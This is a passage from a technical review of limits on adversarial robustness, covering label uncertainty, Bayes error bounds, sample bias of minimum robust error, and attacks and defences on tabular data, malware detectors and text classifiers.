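The concentration function does not depend on labels, so swapping the labels of all the images or assigning them at random would leave it unchanged. The search can therefore put the errors where no real classifier would make them.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows this with two Gaussian clouds and a boundary halfway between them. In one dimension, suppose the clouds are centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of the input. The region that expands least is the far end of one cloud, where every input is easy to classify. If it contains 5% of the probability, it expands to 11% at a budget of 0.5. A trained classifier would more plausibly err near the boundary, where a band around zero with the same 5% expands to 14%.

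To rule out implausible errors on real images, Zhang and Evans use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. If η_y(x) is the share of weight that class y gets for image x, and c(x) is the official label, the label uncertainty of the image is

$$1-\eta_{c(x)}(x)+\max_{y\ne c(x)}\eta_y(x).$$

This is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another class is equally popular, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different class. For a picture labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog, it is 0.8. If the official label were "dog", it would be 1.2.

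The images that leading CIFAR-10 models misclassify have much higher average label uncertainty than randomly chosen images. Zhang and Evans therefore repeat the search for slowly expanding regions, but accept only regions whose average uncertainty is at least γ, a threshold that roughly matches the uncertainty of the misclassified images. At both usual budgets (8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2), this condition makes the estimated attainable robustness much lower, which brings it closer to that of trained models. They conclude that uncertain images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

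The result fits Bartoldson's finding that people also disagree about some of the attacked images that Bartoldson's network got wrong. But γ comes from the mistakes of existing models, so the estimate describes classifiers that make the same kind of mistakes. A better classifier might learn to classify the ambiguous images correctly and make only a few errors elsewhere. The search is also still heuristic, so finding a better region could raise the estimate again. The lower estimate is therefore no more valid than the earlier ones as an upper limit on future classifiers.

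Zhang and Evans propose letting a classifier abstain on images with uncertain labels, because both clean and robust accuracy are lower on them.

### Bayes error

All the calculations so far assume that each input has one true class. If the same input can belong to different classes, even the best classifier is sometimes wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. In the example with clouds centred at −2 and 2, suppose the label now records which cloud an input came from. The clouds overlap, so the best classifier has 2.3% error. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 raises the lowest possible error to 6.7%, because the attacker can push more inputs into the overlap.

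Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, apply this idea to real datasets. They estimate how the classes overlap once the attacker can move the inputs, and derive an upper bound on certified robust accuracy, which is 67.49% for CIFAR-10. They compare it with the best certified accuracy from training methods, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. These figures seem to be for an L∞ budget of 2/255. Melis and colleagues have since reached 65.1% at that budget.

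Unlike the concentration estimates, this bound is meant as a true ceiling. It comes from unavoidable overlap, so it should apply to the robust accuracy of every classifier, certified or not. But the record network keeps 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its true robust accuracy can only be higher at smaller budgets. If 67.49% were the limit, AutoAttack must be failing to find adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. This is possible, but larger collections of attacks have barely lowered such figures under L∞.

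The bound also conflicts with the distance-based limit of 100% unless the classes overlap among images outside the dataset. Zhang and Sun must estimate that overlap from a limited number of images in 3,072 dimensions, and an estimate that spreads the classes too widely would make the bound too low. The 67.49% figure is better treated as an estimate that depends on their model of the data than as an established limit for CIFAR-10.

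The limit is milder for probabilistic robustness, which only requires a classifier to withstand most random changes within the budget, not the worst one. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the lowest possible error under this goal is at least the Bayes error against worst-case changes in a much smaller neighbourhood.

### Classes that occupy very little space

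The inevitability theorems apply to data that spreads smoothly over a high-dimensional space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) examines what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. The paper confusingly calls such data "concentrated", meaning that most of a class lies in a set of tiny volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized".

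Suppose all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier labels one region of it "cat". Only cats at least ε inside that region are safe from an attacker who can move an input by an L2 distance of up to ε. In high dimensions, this safe part excludes most of the region's volume. It fills at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball, which is about 10⁻¹⁴¹ for ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072. The classifier can therefore be robust on most cats only if most cats lie within that tiny volume.

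Real images seem to meet this condition easily. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with their principal components and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). On photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The theorem by Shafahi's group covers even perfect classifiers, but with λ = 0.80 it guarantees adversarial examples only when the typical change per pixel value is about half the full range, which is enough to turn every image grey.

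The measured volumes are rough estimates. A box in n dimensions needs more than n images, so the researchers made dozens of altered copies of each photograph to get at least 30,000 per class. Copies of a few hundred originals probably vary less than 30,000 separate photographs would, which would make the boxes too small. Still, λ would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the theorem to matter at ordinary budgets.

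A robust classifier may not exist even when each class occupies a tiny volume, because two such classes can lie next to each other. Pal and colleagues therefore also give a sufficient condition, which requires the classes to be far enough apart. Checking this condition for all possible photographs is infeasible, but in the images researchers have measured, the classes are well separated relative to the usual perturbation budgets.

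Gilmer's spheres show that this optimistic result is compatible with the inevitability theorems. The spheres have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre can be perfectly robust up to a budget of 0.15. But any classifier that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere has an error within about 0.1 of a typical point on that sphere.

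## How far can a limit estimated from a finite dataset be trusted?

A limit computed from the distances between images is exact for those images, but it is usually more useful to know how robust a classifier could be on new ones. The minimum robust error computed from a sample is, on average, lower than the true minimum. For photographs at ordinary perturbation budgets, the computed minimum is zero, and it would probably be zero even if the true minimum were several percent. A positive value is much better evidence about the true minimum than zero is, because the estimate tends to be too low.

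### The direction of the bias

Write V for the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on the population distribution, and Vₙ for the lowest that any classifier can reach on n examples drawn from it. Take any fixed classifier f. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on the sample as f does, so

$$V_n\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\}.$$

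Now average both sides over all possible samples. The right-hand side becomes the true robust error of f, because nobody chose f to suit the sample. This works for every f, including the best one, so

$$\mathbb E[V_n]\;\le\;V.$$

The argument applies to any minimum computed from a sample. *Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017), for example, uses it for timetables.

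Suppose an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, and two classes are equally common. V is then 50%. The best classifier for a sample names whichever class happens to be more common in it, so its error on the sample is below 50% unless there is an exact tie:

| Pictures in the sample | Average Vₙ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 48.7% |

Taking equal numbers from each class would remove the bias here, but not in general.

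The bias never grows with the sample size, as *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) notes for a maximisation problem, where the signs are reversed. This is because an average over n + 1 examples equals the average of the n + 1 averages that each leave one example out. In the larger sample, the same classifier must be used for all of these smaller samples, although each could have its own if taken alone. But the bias can shrink slowly, and *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) found that it was often still significant in large samples.

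It also shows up on real images. Dai and colleagues computed the minimum robust error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 on three sets of images:

| L2 budget | Training images, 1,000 per class | Test images, 1,000 per class | All training images, about 6,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 21.8% | 25.9% |

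The full training set has the highest minimum at every budget, and a larger set would probably have an even higher one. The two smaller sets differ by at most about a point.

A positive value like these supports a firm conclusion. Replacing one example changes Vₙ by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, Vₙ exceeds its own average by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Since that average is at most V, we can say with 95% confidence that

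$$V\;\ge\;V_n-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For the roughly 19,000 training images in the last column, the square-root term is 0.9 percentage points. At a budget of 3, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least about 10% on these three digits. This calculation treats the images as independent draws, which is only roughly true because the same people wrote many of them.

### Few conflicts in high dimension

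When Vₙ is zero, the inequality gives no information about V. In the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds centred at −2 and 2, V is 6.7% at an L2 budget of 0.5. If we append extra values to every input, each of them random noise with standard deviation 1 and unrelated to the class, V stays the same because the best classifier ignores them. But the noise increases the distances between examples, and two examples conflict only if they are at most 1 apart, so Vₙ can fall to zero.

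With 5,000 examples per class there are 25 million pairs from different classes. Each conflict can force at most one error in 10,000 examples, which gives an upper limit on the average Vₙ:

| Values per input | Expected conflicts | Average Vₙ is at most | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74 | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.04% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.001% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.0000001 | practically 0% | 6.7% |

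With 20 values, you would need about 15 million examples per class to expect a single conflict. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image don't vary independently, but estimates of the dataset's intrinsic dimension still range from 9 to 32.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) compares the lowest cross-entropy loss on simulated Gaussian samples with its known population value. The two were close in 2 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the samples had no conflicts at small perturbation budgets, even though the class distributions overlap. On real images, the minimum loss rose with the number of images. With 5,000 images in each of two classes, it was still zero up to an L2 budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10.

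They also trained networks adversarially on the two CIFAR-10 classes at an L2 budget of 1. The loss under attack on the training images fell to zero, matching the computed minimum. On test images, robust accuracy was just above 50%, hardly better than guessing between the two classes. A computed minimum of zero is compatible with two explanations. The true minimum may be well above zero even though the sample doesn't show it, or a very robust classifier may exist that adversarial training can't find from 10,000 images.

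### The central limit theorems of 2026

A central limit theorem describes how an estimate varies from sample to sample when the sample is large. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two such theorems for the minimum robust risk over all possible classifiers.

Neither theorem covers the usual hard budget, which lets the attacker move each example by up to ε and no further, because under it an arbitrarily small change in the data can halve the minimum error. Kim and Kwon show this with three equally likely examples from three classes, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an L1 budget of 1. The attacker can move all three to the origin, so the minimum error is 2/3. If the third example starts slightly further left, at (−1.001, 0), the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the minimum error drops to 1/3.

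They therefore penalize every move the attacker makes, for instance by (distance/ε)^p with p above 1, and subtract the penalty from the error. As p grows, this approaches the hard budget. An error adds at most 1, and the penalty for moving further than ε is more than 1, so the attacker never gains from a longer move. The softened minimum is therefore never above the usual minimum error and remains a valid, though weaker, limit. With two classes and p = 10, a pair of examples ε apart counts as 0.998 of a conflict and a pair 1.8ε apart as 0.30, while under the hard budget both count fully.

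#### A theorem centred on the sample average

From here on, V and Vₙ are the softened versions. The first theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb E[V_n]\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}[g(X,Y)]\big).$$

g(x, y) measures how well the best classifier does on one example. It is the probability the classifier assigns to the right class after the worst attack, plus the penalty for that attack. Since g lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and the standard error of its average over 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point.

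The theorem describes the spread of Vₙ around its own average, which may be far below V. Kim and Kwon call the result only partially satisfactory for this reason. It also holds only as n grows without limit, and gives no threshold for how large n must be. In the 20-dimensional Gaussian example, practically every sample anyone could collect gives an estimate of exactly zero, so the estimates agree with each other but are wrong.

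#### A theorem centred on the population value

The second theorem measures error relative to a population value, but for a smoothed distribution, in which every image has random noise added. If V^χ is the minimum risk on the smoothed population and Vₙ^χ is the minimum on the smoothed sample, then √n(Vₙ^χ − V^χ) also approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. With smoothing, the error therefore shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, and the bias is negligible at that scale.

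However, a lower bound on V^χ isn't a lower bound on V. Noise can only make classification harder, because a classifier that receives a clean image could always add the noise itself, so V^χ is at least as large as V. Smoothing raises the minimum while softening the budget lowers it, so the minimum with both changes could lie on either side of the usual minimum robust error.

Smoothing is also difficult in practice. A smoothed sample spreads each image over a continuous cloud, which a computer would normally approximate with a finite number of noisy copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in 3,072 dimensions, two copies of the same image are typically about 20 apart in L2, so conflicts among the copies would again be very rare and the bias would return.

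#### Uniqueness with two classes

Both theorems require the optimal function g to be unique, since otherwise the variance isn't well defined. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that g is unique if each class has a density on a connected region and the best attack leaves some examples unpaired. If the attack pairs every example, adding a constant to g for one class and subtracting it for the other gives another optimal g, generally with a different variance, so the theorems don't apply.

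With more than two classes, they prove that the best attack is unique, but they still assume that g is unique. Nobody has therefore shown that the conditions hold for CIFAR-10 with all ten classes. It is also doubtful that photographs have a density in the full 3,072 dimensions, because their intrinsic dimension is much lower. Gaussian smoothing would produce a density, but only for the noisy images.

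#### How fast the error shrinks

Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on the population than the best classifier overall. The excess is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. The same argument bounds the bias of Vₙ. For inputs with d ≥ 3 values, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d). If the data have a lower intrinsic dimension, a second version of the bound allows roughly that dimension to replace d:

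| Dimension | n^(−1/d) for 50,000 images | Increase in data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 | 512 times |
| 32 | 0.71 | 4 billion times |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | about 10⁹²⁵ times |

The constants in front are large, so the bound is far above 100% for any existing image dataset. They grow as the budget shrinks or as the softened cost approaches the hard budget. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error may shrink much faster, for example when the classes are far apart.

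The theorems show that the softened estimate converges to the right value, and the first also describes its spread when the dataset is large. They don't provide a usable confidence interval for the minimum robust error of CIFAR-10.

### The wrong population, norm or labels

More data from the same source doesn't help if the classifier will be used on inputs from a different one. Xiong and colleagues leave stability under distribution shift out of their definition of robustness, but a shift can change the limit being estimated. If the minimum robust error is V on the original source and a share a of future inputs comes from a new source, the new minimum lies between (1 − a)V and (1 − a)V + a. When V is 5% and a tenth of the inputs are new, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%. A change in class proportions can also change the limit. In the grey-picture example, the minimum error is 50% when the classes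 are equally common but 10% when one of them makes up 90% of the inputs.

The chosen classes can be just as unrepresentative. When Dai and colleagues computed the minimum for every pair of classes, only a few pairs had high values. On MNIST, these were 4 with 9 and 7 with 9. We therefore can't infer much about all ten digits from a limit for 3s and 7s.

On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4, the pairs with the highest values were bird and deer, bird and frog, and frog and deer. Cat and dog was not among them, though most people would probably consider it the hardest pair. L2 distance evidently does not measure how alike two animals look, and may mostly reflect the background.

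A norm is also an imperfect measure of whether a change is small. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the pixel range doesn't alter its content, but the change is three times the usual L∞ budget and eleven times the usual L2 budget. A limit estimated at the usual budgets doesn't cover such changes, so it may overstate how robust a classifier can be on inputs that people would find easy. On the other hand, an L2 budget of 4 lets an attacker repaint five pixels from black to white. The human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images found that some attacks change the object itself, and counting the resulting answers as errors makes the estimated minimum error too high. The method also works without a norm, for any set of allowed changes, such as small shifts and changes of brightness, as long as we can check which images conflict.

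Wrong labels on a share η of the examples can move Vₙ up or down by at most η, and usually they don't change it at all. If 1% of labels in the population are wrong at random, no classifier can have an error below 1% measured against those labels, but Vₙ stays at zero unless a mislabelled image lies close to an image with a different label. Two copies of a picture with different labels, as in SVHN, conflict at every budget. Copies with the same label make the dataset look larger than it is, and copies shared between training and test images make a held-out check too easy.

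### Computing cost

Ten times as many images means a hundred times as many pairs to compare and a thousand times as many possible groups of three. For two classes, a specialized algorithm by Bhagoji and colleagues takes tens of seconds on 5,000 images per class, up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver. On CIFAR-10 at budgets above 5.6, the general-purpose solver took more than 10,000 seconds. With more classes, researchers often use fewer images or ignore conflicts among larger groups. Both shortcuts lower the estimate, adding to the bias from sampling.

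### Reporting an estimate

The following procedure makes these errors visible:

1. State the source of the data, the classes and their proportions, the norm and the budget.
2. Look for duplicates and wrong labels, and give the result with and without the doubtful images.
3. Compute Vₙ at several sample sizes, for example 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images per class. If it is still rising at the largest size, say so.
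4. Where there is enough data, repeat the calculation on separate batches, as *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches* (2014) describes. Their average estimates E[Vₙ] for that batch size, and their spread gives a standard error. It doesn't remove the bias.
5. Report the number of conflicts. If there are none, describe the result as "no limit found" and not as "perfect robustness is possible".
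6. If Vₙ is positive, give the 95% lower bound on V from McDiarmid's inequality.
7. Give an upper bound on V from held-out data. The certified accuracy of any classifier on images that played no part in its training will do, with its confidence interval, because the best possible classifier must be at least that good.
8. State the direction of each approximation: too low for small samples, missing conflicts and softened budgets, too high for added noise, and unknown for label errors and distribution shift.
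9. Repeat the calculation on separately collected data if the classifier will be used elsewhere.

For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the training images contain no conflicts, so the lower bound they give on the minimum robust error is zero. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% on test images shows that the minimum is at most about 60%. The record network's 73.7% accuracy under attack suggests that it is at most about 26%, but attacks can't prove this.

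## Do the findings hold for data other than images?

Adversarial training also helps on tabular data and malware, but the perturbation budgets used for images make little sense there. Generated data gives less predictable gains than it does on CIFAR-10. Rounding the input, which failed on photographs, works well against typos in text. There is much less evidence for these findings than for those on images, since most of the studies that Xiong and colleagues reviewed tested only images.

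### Threat models without a norm

For images, a small L2 or L∞ budget roughly limits an attacker to changes that a person would not notice. But people don't look at the bytes of a program, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. A small budget can be too strict for malware, because an attacker can add any amount of useless material as long as the file still runs. It can also be too permissive, because changing a single byte may stop the program from working.

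Tables have rules that link one column to another. In a loan application for an amount A at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the monthly instalment has to be

$$\frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

The monthly instalment on a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months is 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 dollars but leaves the instalment alone, the two no longer match, and the lender's software can reject the record before it reaches the classifier. An attack designed for images may also produce a record in which the payment card is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Applicants also can't edit their credit history, although they can choose how much to borrow.

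One way to express such limits is to replace distance with cost. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) represents the changes an attacker could make as a graph, with a cost for each step. A standard search algorithm then finds the lowest-cost version of the input that fools the classifier. If that cost exceeds the attacker's budget, the classifier is provably robust on the original input. This works only when the graph is small enough to search.

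The way a test handles the rules can change its result completely. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked the same kind of network on about 26,800 loan records from the company Lending Club, always with the same budget:

| Attack | Valid records with a changed prediction |
|---|---|
| Ignores the rules; invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 |
| Recalculates the instalment after every step | 2,071 |
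| Also changes only fields that the borrower controls | 2,832 |

The counts are averages over three runs. The network looks almost perfectly safe in the first test only because the attack was bad at producing valid records. Oddly, the most restricted attacker does best. The last two attacks changed about the same number of predictions, but freezing the other fields stopped the attack from breaking other rules.

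On a dataset of online payments, restricting the attacker had the opposite effect, cutting the count from 94 to 4. The network relied mostly on fields there that the attacker couldn't change.

### Adversarial training and generated data for tables

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested more than 200 models on five real datasets: credit scoring, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. Each dataset has between 7 and 360 rules. Their attack, with an L2 budget of 0.5, first follows the gradient while repairing broken rules, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the remaining inputs.

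These are the robust accuracies of five types of network on two of the datasets, without generated data:

| Network | Credit: ordinary training | Credit: adversarial training | Phishing: ordinary training | Phishing: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
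| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 91.8% |

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases, but their results include exceptions, such as the STG network on credit scoring. Its accuracy on unmodified bad loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, so the training itself had failed.

Some of the gains are also misleading. Robust accuracy here is measured only on the class an attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing addresses, so a network that flags everything would score 100%. The adversarially trained TabNet comes close to doing this. Its overall accuracy on unmodified addresses is 70%, which means it flags about 59% of the legitimate ones. RLN's improvement on credit scoring is more convincing because its overall accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%.

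Simonetto and colleagues tested adversarial training with extra data from each of five generators and from a version of CutMix that mixes the columns of two records from the same class. In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, at least one of these six methods beat adversarial training alone. This comparison favours extra data because it sets the best of six attempts against a single one. No method was consistently best, though CutMix, the simplest, came first most often (7 of 20). On the botnet data, training with records from one generator made TabTransformer flag nearly all traffic as malicious, and its overall accuracy was about 4%. Generating more data is therefore worth trying on tabular data, but its effect needs to be checked in each case.

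Zeng and colleagues also found adversarial training to be the best defence for neural networks on the three datasets with rules. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve. On the loan data, where random guessing scores about 0.20, an undefended network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under attack. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. This result is suspicious because it is higher than the undefended network's score without an attack, and an attack stronger than their ten gradient steps might lower it. Clipping unusual values before classification, a simple form of input cleaning, left the score under attack at 0.105.

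Newer models for tabular data are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A tabular foundation model takes up to about 10,000 labelled records as context and classifies new ones without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) found that two leading models had only 9.0% and 10.2% robust accuracy on credit scoring. Replacing records in the context with attacked copies, without changing the model's weights, raised robust accuracy to as much as 41.2%. This worked better than adversarially fine-tuning the weights.

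### Decision trees and a dataset limit for tables

Many companies use decision trees for tabular data. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and gives an answer at the end of each path. If an attacker can change each value only within a fixed range, a program can list every endpoint the attacker can reach, which makes guarantees much easier to compute than for neural networks. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trains sums of many small trees to minimize a proven upper bound on their loss under attack. The resulting models beat adversarial training on all eight datasets tested. On images, certified training has so far sacrificed accuracy to obtain proofs, so a different guideline applies to trees on tabular data.

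Tabular datasets also limit how robust a classifier can be. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) applied essentially the same matching method as Bhagoji's group to eight small datasets, with every column scaled from 0 to 1. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the limit on robust accuracy for a blood donor dataset was no better than the accuracy of always predicting the more common class. The same budget had no effect on the limit for a printing fault dataset.

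The limits are far more informative than the 100% limit for CIFAR-10, probably because tabular datasets have few columns, so records from different classes often lie close together. In some cases, even a decision tree only one or two splits deep matched the limit on its training data.

Vos and Verwer suggest computing the limit on robust accuracy before choosing a budget, so that the test is neither trivial nor hopeless. However, their attacker can combine changes freely. Rules like the instalment formula would rule out some combinations, so the true limit could be higher.

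### Malware

Gimenez and colleagues use the fact that adding things to a program is much easier than removing them. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code can raise but not easily lower, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. They then trained monotone detectors, whose score for "malicious" never falls when a feature rises. If such a detector flags a file, no amount of adding can make the file look harmless, so the certificate has no perturbation budget.

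A monotone detector's guarantee requires suitable features. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, includes the share of each byte value in a file's readable text. An attacker can easily lower the share of one byte value by adding text made of other characters, so a monotone detector gives no guarantee on EMBER.

To test the detectors, Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware files that each detector had caught. In the table, detection is the chance that a malware file gets a higher score than a harmless one, and robustness is the share of the 200 files that no attack could disguise:

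| Detector | EMBER: detection | EMBER: robustness | 40 features: detection | 40 features: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

Only the monotone detector's 100% is proven, and the proof fails if an attacker can lower the value of one of the features. The other figures come from attacks that used only the detectors' outputs and ran for at most 60 seconds each.

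The monotonicity that makes the proof possible also makes the detector miss much more malware. If a monotone detector flags a small piece of malware, it must also flag any large, harmless program whose values are at least as high on all 40 features, so avoiding that false alarm means missing the malware.

The same comparison could give an upper limit, for a given dataset, on the accuracy of every detector that uses these features. If the attacker can raise the features freely, each such pair is a conflict, and matching the pairs would give the limit. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for malware.

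Feature selection is therefore much more useful here than for MNIST, where removing near-constant pixels did little. Gimenez and colleagues automated it by dropping every EMBER feature whose value fell in any of 1,033 example attacks. A random forest trained on the remaining features had a 95.2% detection rate, and none of the attacks succeeded. Adversarial training also worked, giving about 95% robustness without reducing detection.

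The malware networks in TabularBench had robust accuracies of 93% to 97% even without a defence. This isn't strong evidence that malware detectors are robust, because an L2 budget of 0.5 across 24,222 features may be far smaller than what real changes to a file produce.

#### Smoothing by deleting features

Randomised smoothing needs a different kind of noise for malware, because adding Gaussian noise to a program's bytes would be meaningless. One alternative deletes random parts of the input and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) divide EMBER's 2,381 features into groups of about 50. For each of 50 copies of the input, they keep 80% of the groups, set the others to zero, and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They then compute a certificate from the votes.

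The votes alone can't support a certificate with these settings. If an attacker changes one feature, the new value survives unaltered in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the copies, and a detector that reacted to it could change its answer on all of them. The majority would then flip, even if the original vote had been unanimous. A valid certificate would need extra information about the detector or far more deletion. For example, if only 5 of 48 groups were kept, changes to five groups would reach only about 44% of the copies. The vote would then be safe if the detector were almost always right with a tenth of its usual information, which is a demanding condition.

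### Robust encodings for text

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, consider an attacker who can make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, but must leave the first and last letters alone. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million allowed versions. Their defence maps many spellings to one token before classification:

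1. Take the 100,000 most common words and join any two that share a possible typo.
2. Divide the words into clusters and give each cluster one token.
3. Map any other string to the token of the most common word it could be a typo of, or to an "unknown" token if there is none.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the resulting tokens.

"Aet", for example, could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the token for "at". Putting all joined words into one cluster makes the tokens as stable as possible, but many different words then become indistinguishable. Jones and colleagues therefore choose clusters that maximise

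$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}.$$

Stab is higher when the typos of a common word map to few different tokens, and Fid is higher when common words keep separate tokens. γ is set to 0.3.

The classifier only ever sees tokens, so a program can list every token sequence that the attacker could cause and run the classifier on each. For 66% of the sentences in a set of film reviews, there is only one. This gives the exact robust accuracy instead of upper and lower bounds. (In the very rare cases with more than 10,000 sequences, they count the attack as successful.)

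Averaged over six language tasks, with the language model BERT as the classifier, the results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| One cluster for all joined words | 72.7% | 70.0% (exact) |
| Balanced clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% (exact) |

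The first three figures in the last column come from a limited search for harmful typos, so the true values are probably lower. Random typos helped little, as random noise had on MNIST. Gradient-based adversarial training couldn't be compared because BERT splits words into pieces, and a typo can change the number of pieces. Clean accuracy fell by 10 points, a loss also seen with images.

Rounding protects text better than photographs because most strings of letters aren't words. The gaps between words leave room for typos, much as the gap between black and white on MNIST leaves room for small changes in pixel values. The guarantee covers only the chosen attack, so replacing a word with a synonym can still fool a classifier protected against typos.

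A dataset limit for typos would be easy to define, but apparently no one has computed one. A single allowed typo turns "I hate to recommend this film" into "I have to recommend this film", so no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Such pairs are probably rare in any finite collection of reviews, so, as on CIFAR-10, the limit would be close to 100%.

### Large language models

Larger networks were more robust on CIFAR-10, but this finding only partly holds for language models. According to a summary by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. At a fixed model size, spending more compute on attacks currently improves them faster than defences improve. Defences scale better on larger models, so the balance could eventually shift towards defence.

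Formal guarantees are harder to scale. Jones and colleagues noted in 2020 that the bounds from certified training were already useless for BERT, which is tiny compared with current models. Randomised smoothing would take a huge amount of compute if it meant running a large language model 100,000 times per input, and Gaussian noise doesn't apply to words. Robust encodings are more practical, since they work with any classifier and usually require only a few runs per sentence. A large spam classifier could therefore have an exact guarantee against typos, though not against rewording.

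It isn't clear what a robustness guarantee for a chatbot should cover. Users may write anything, so there is no original input for an attack to stay close to, and many different answers may be acceptable. Researchers have to specify which prompts an attacker may use and which answers count as failures before they can compute a robust accuracy or a dataset limit.
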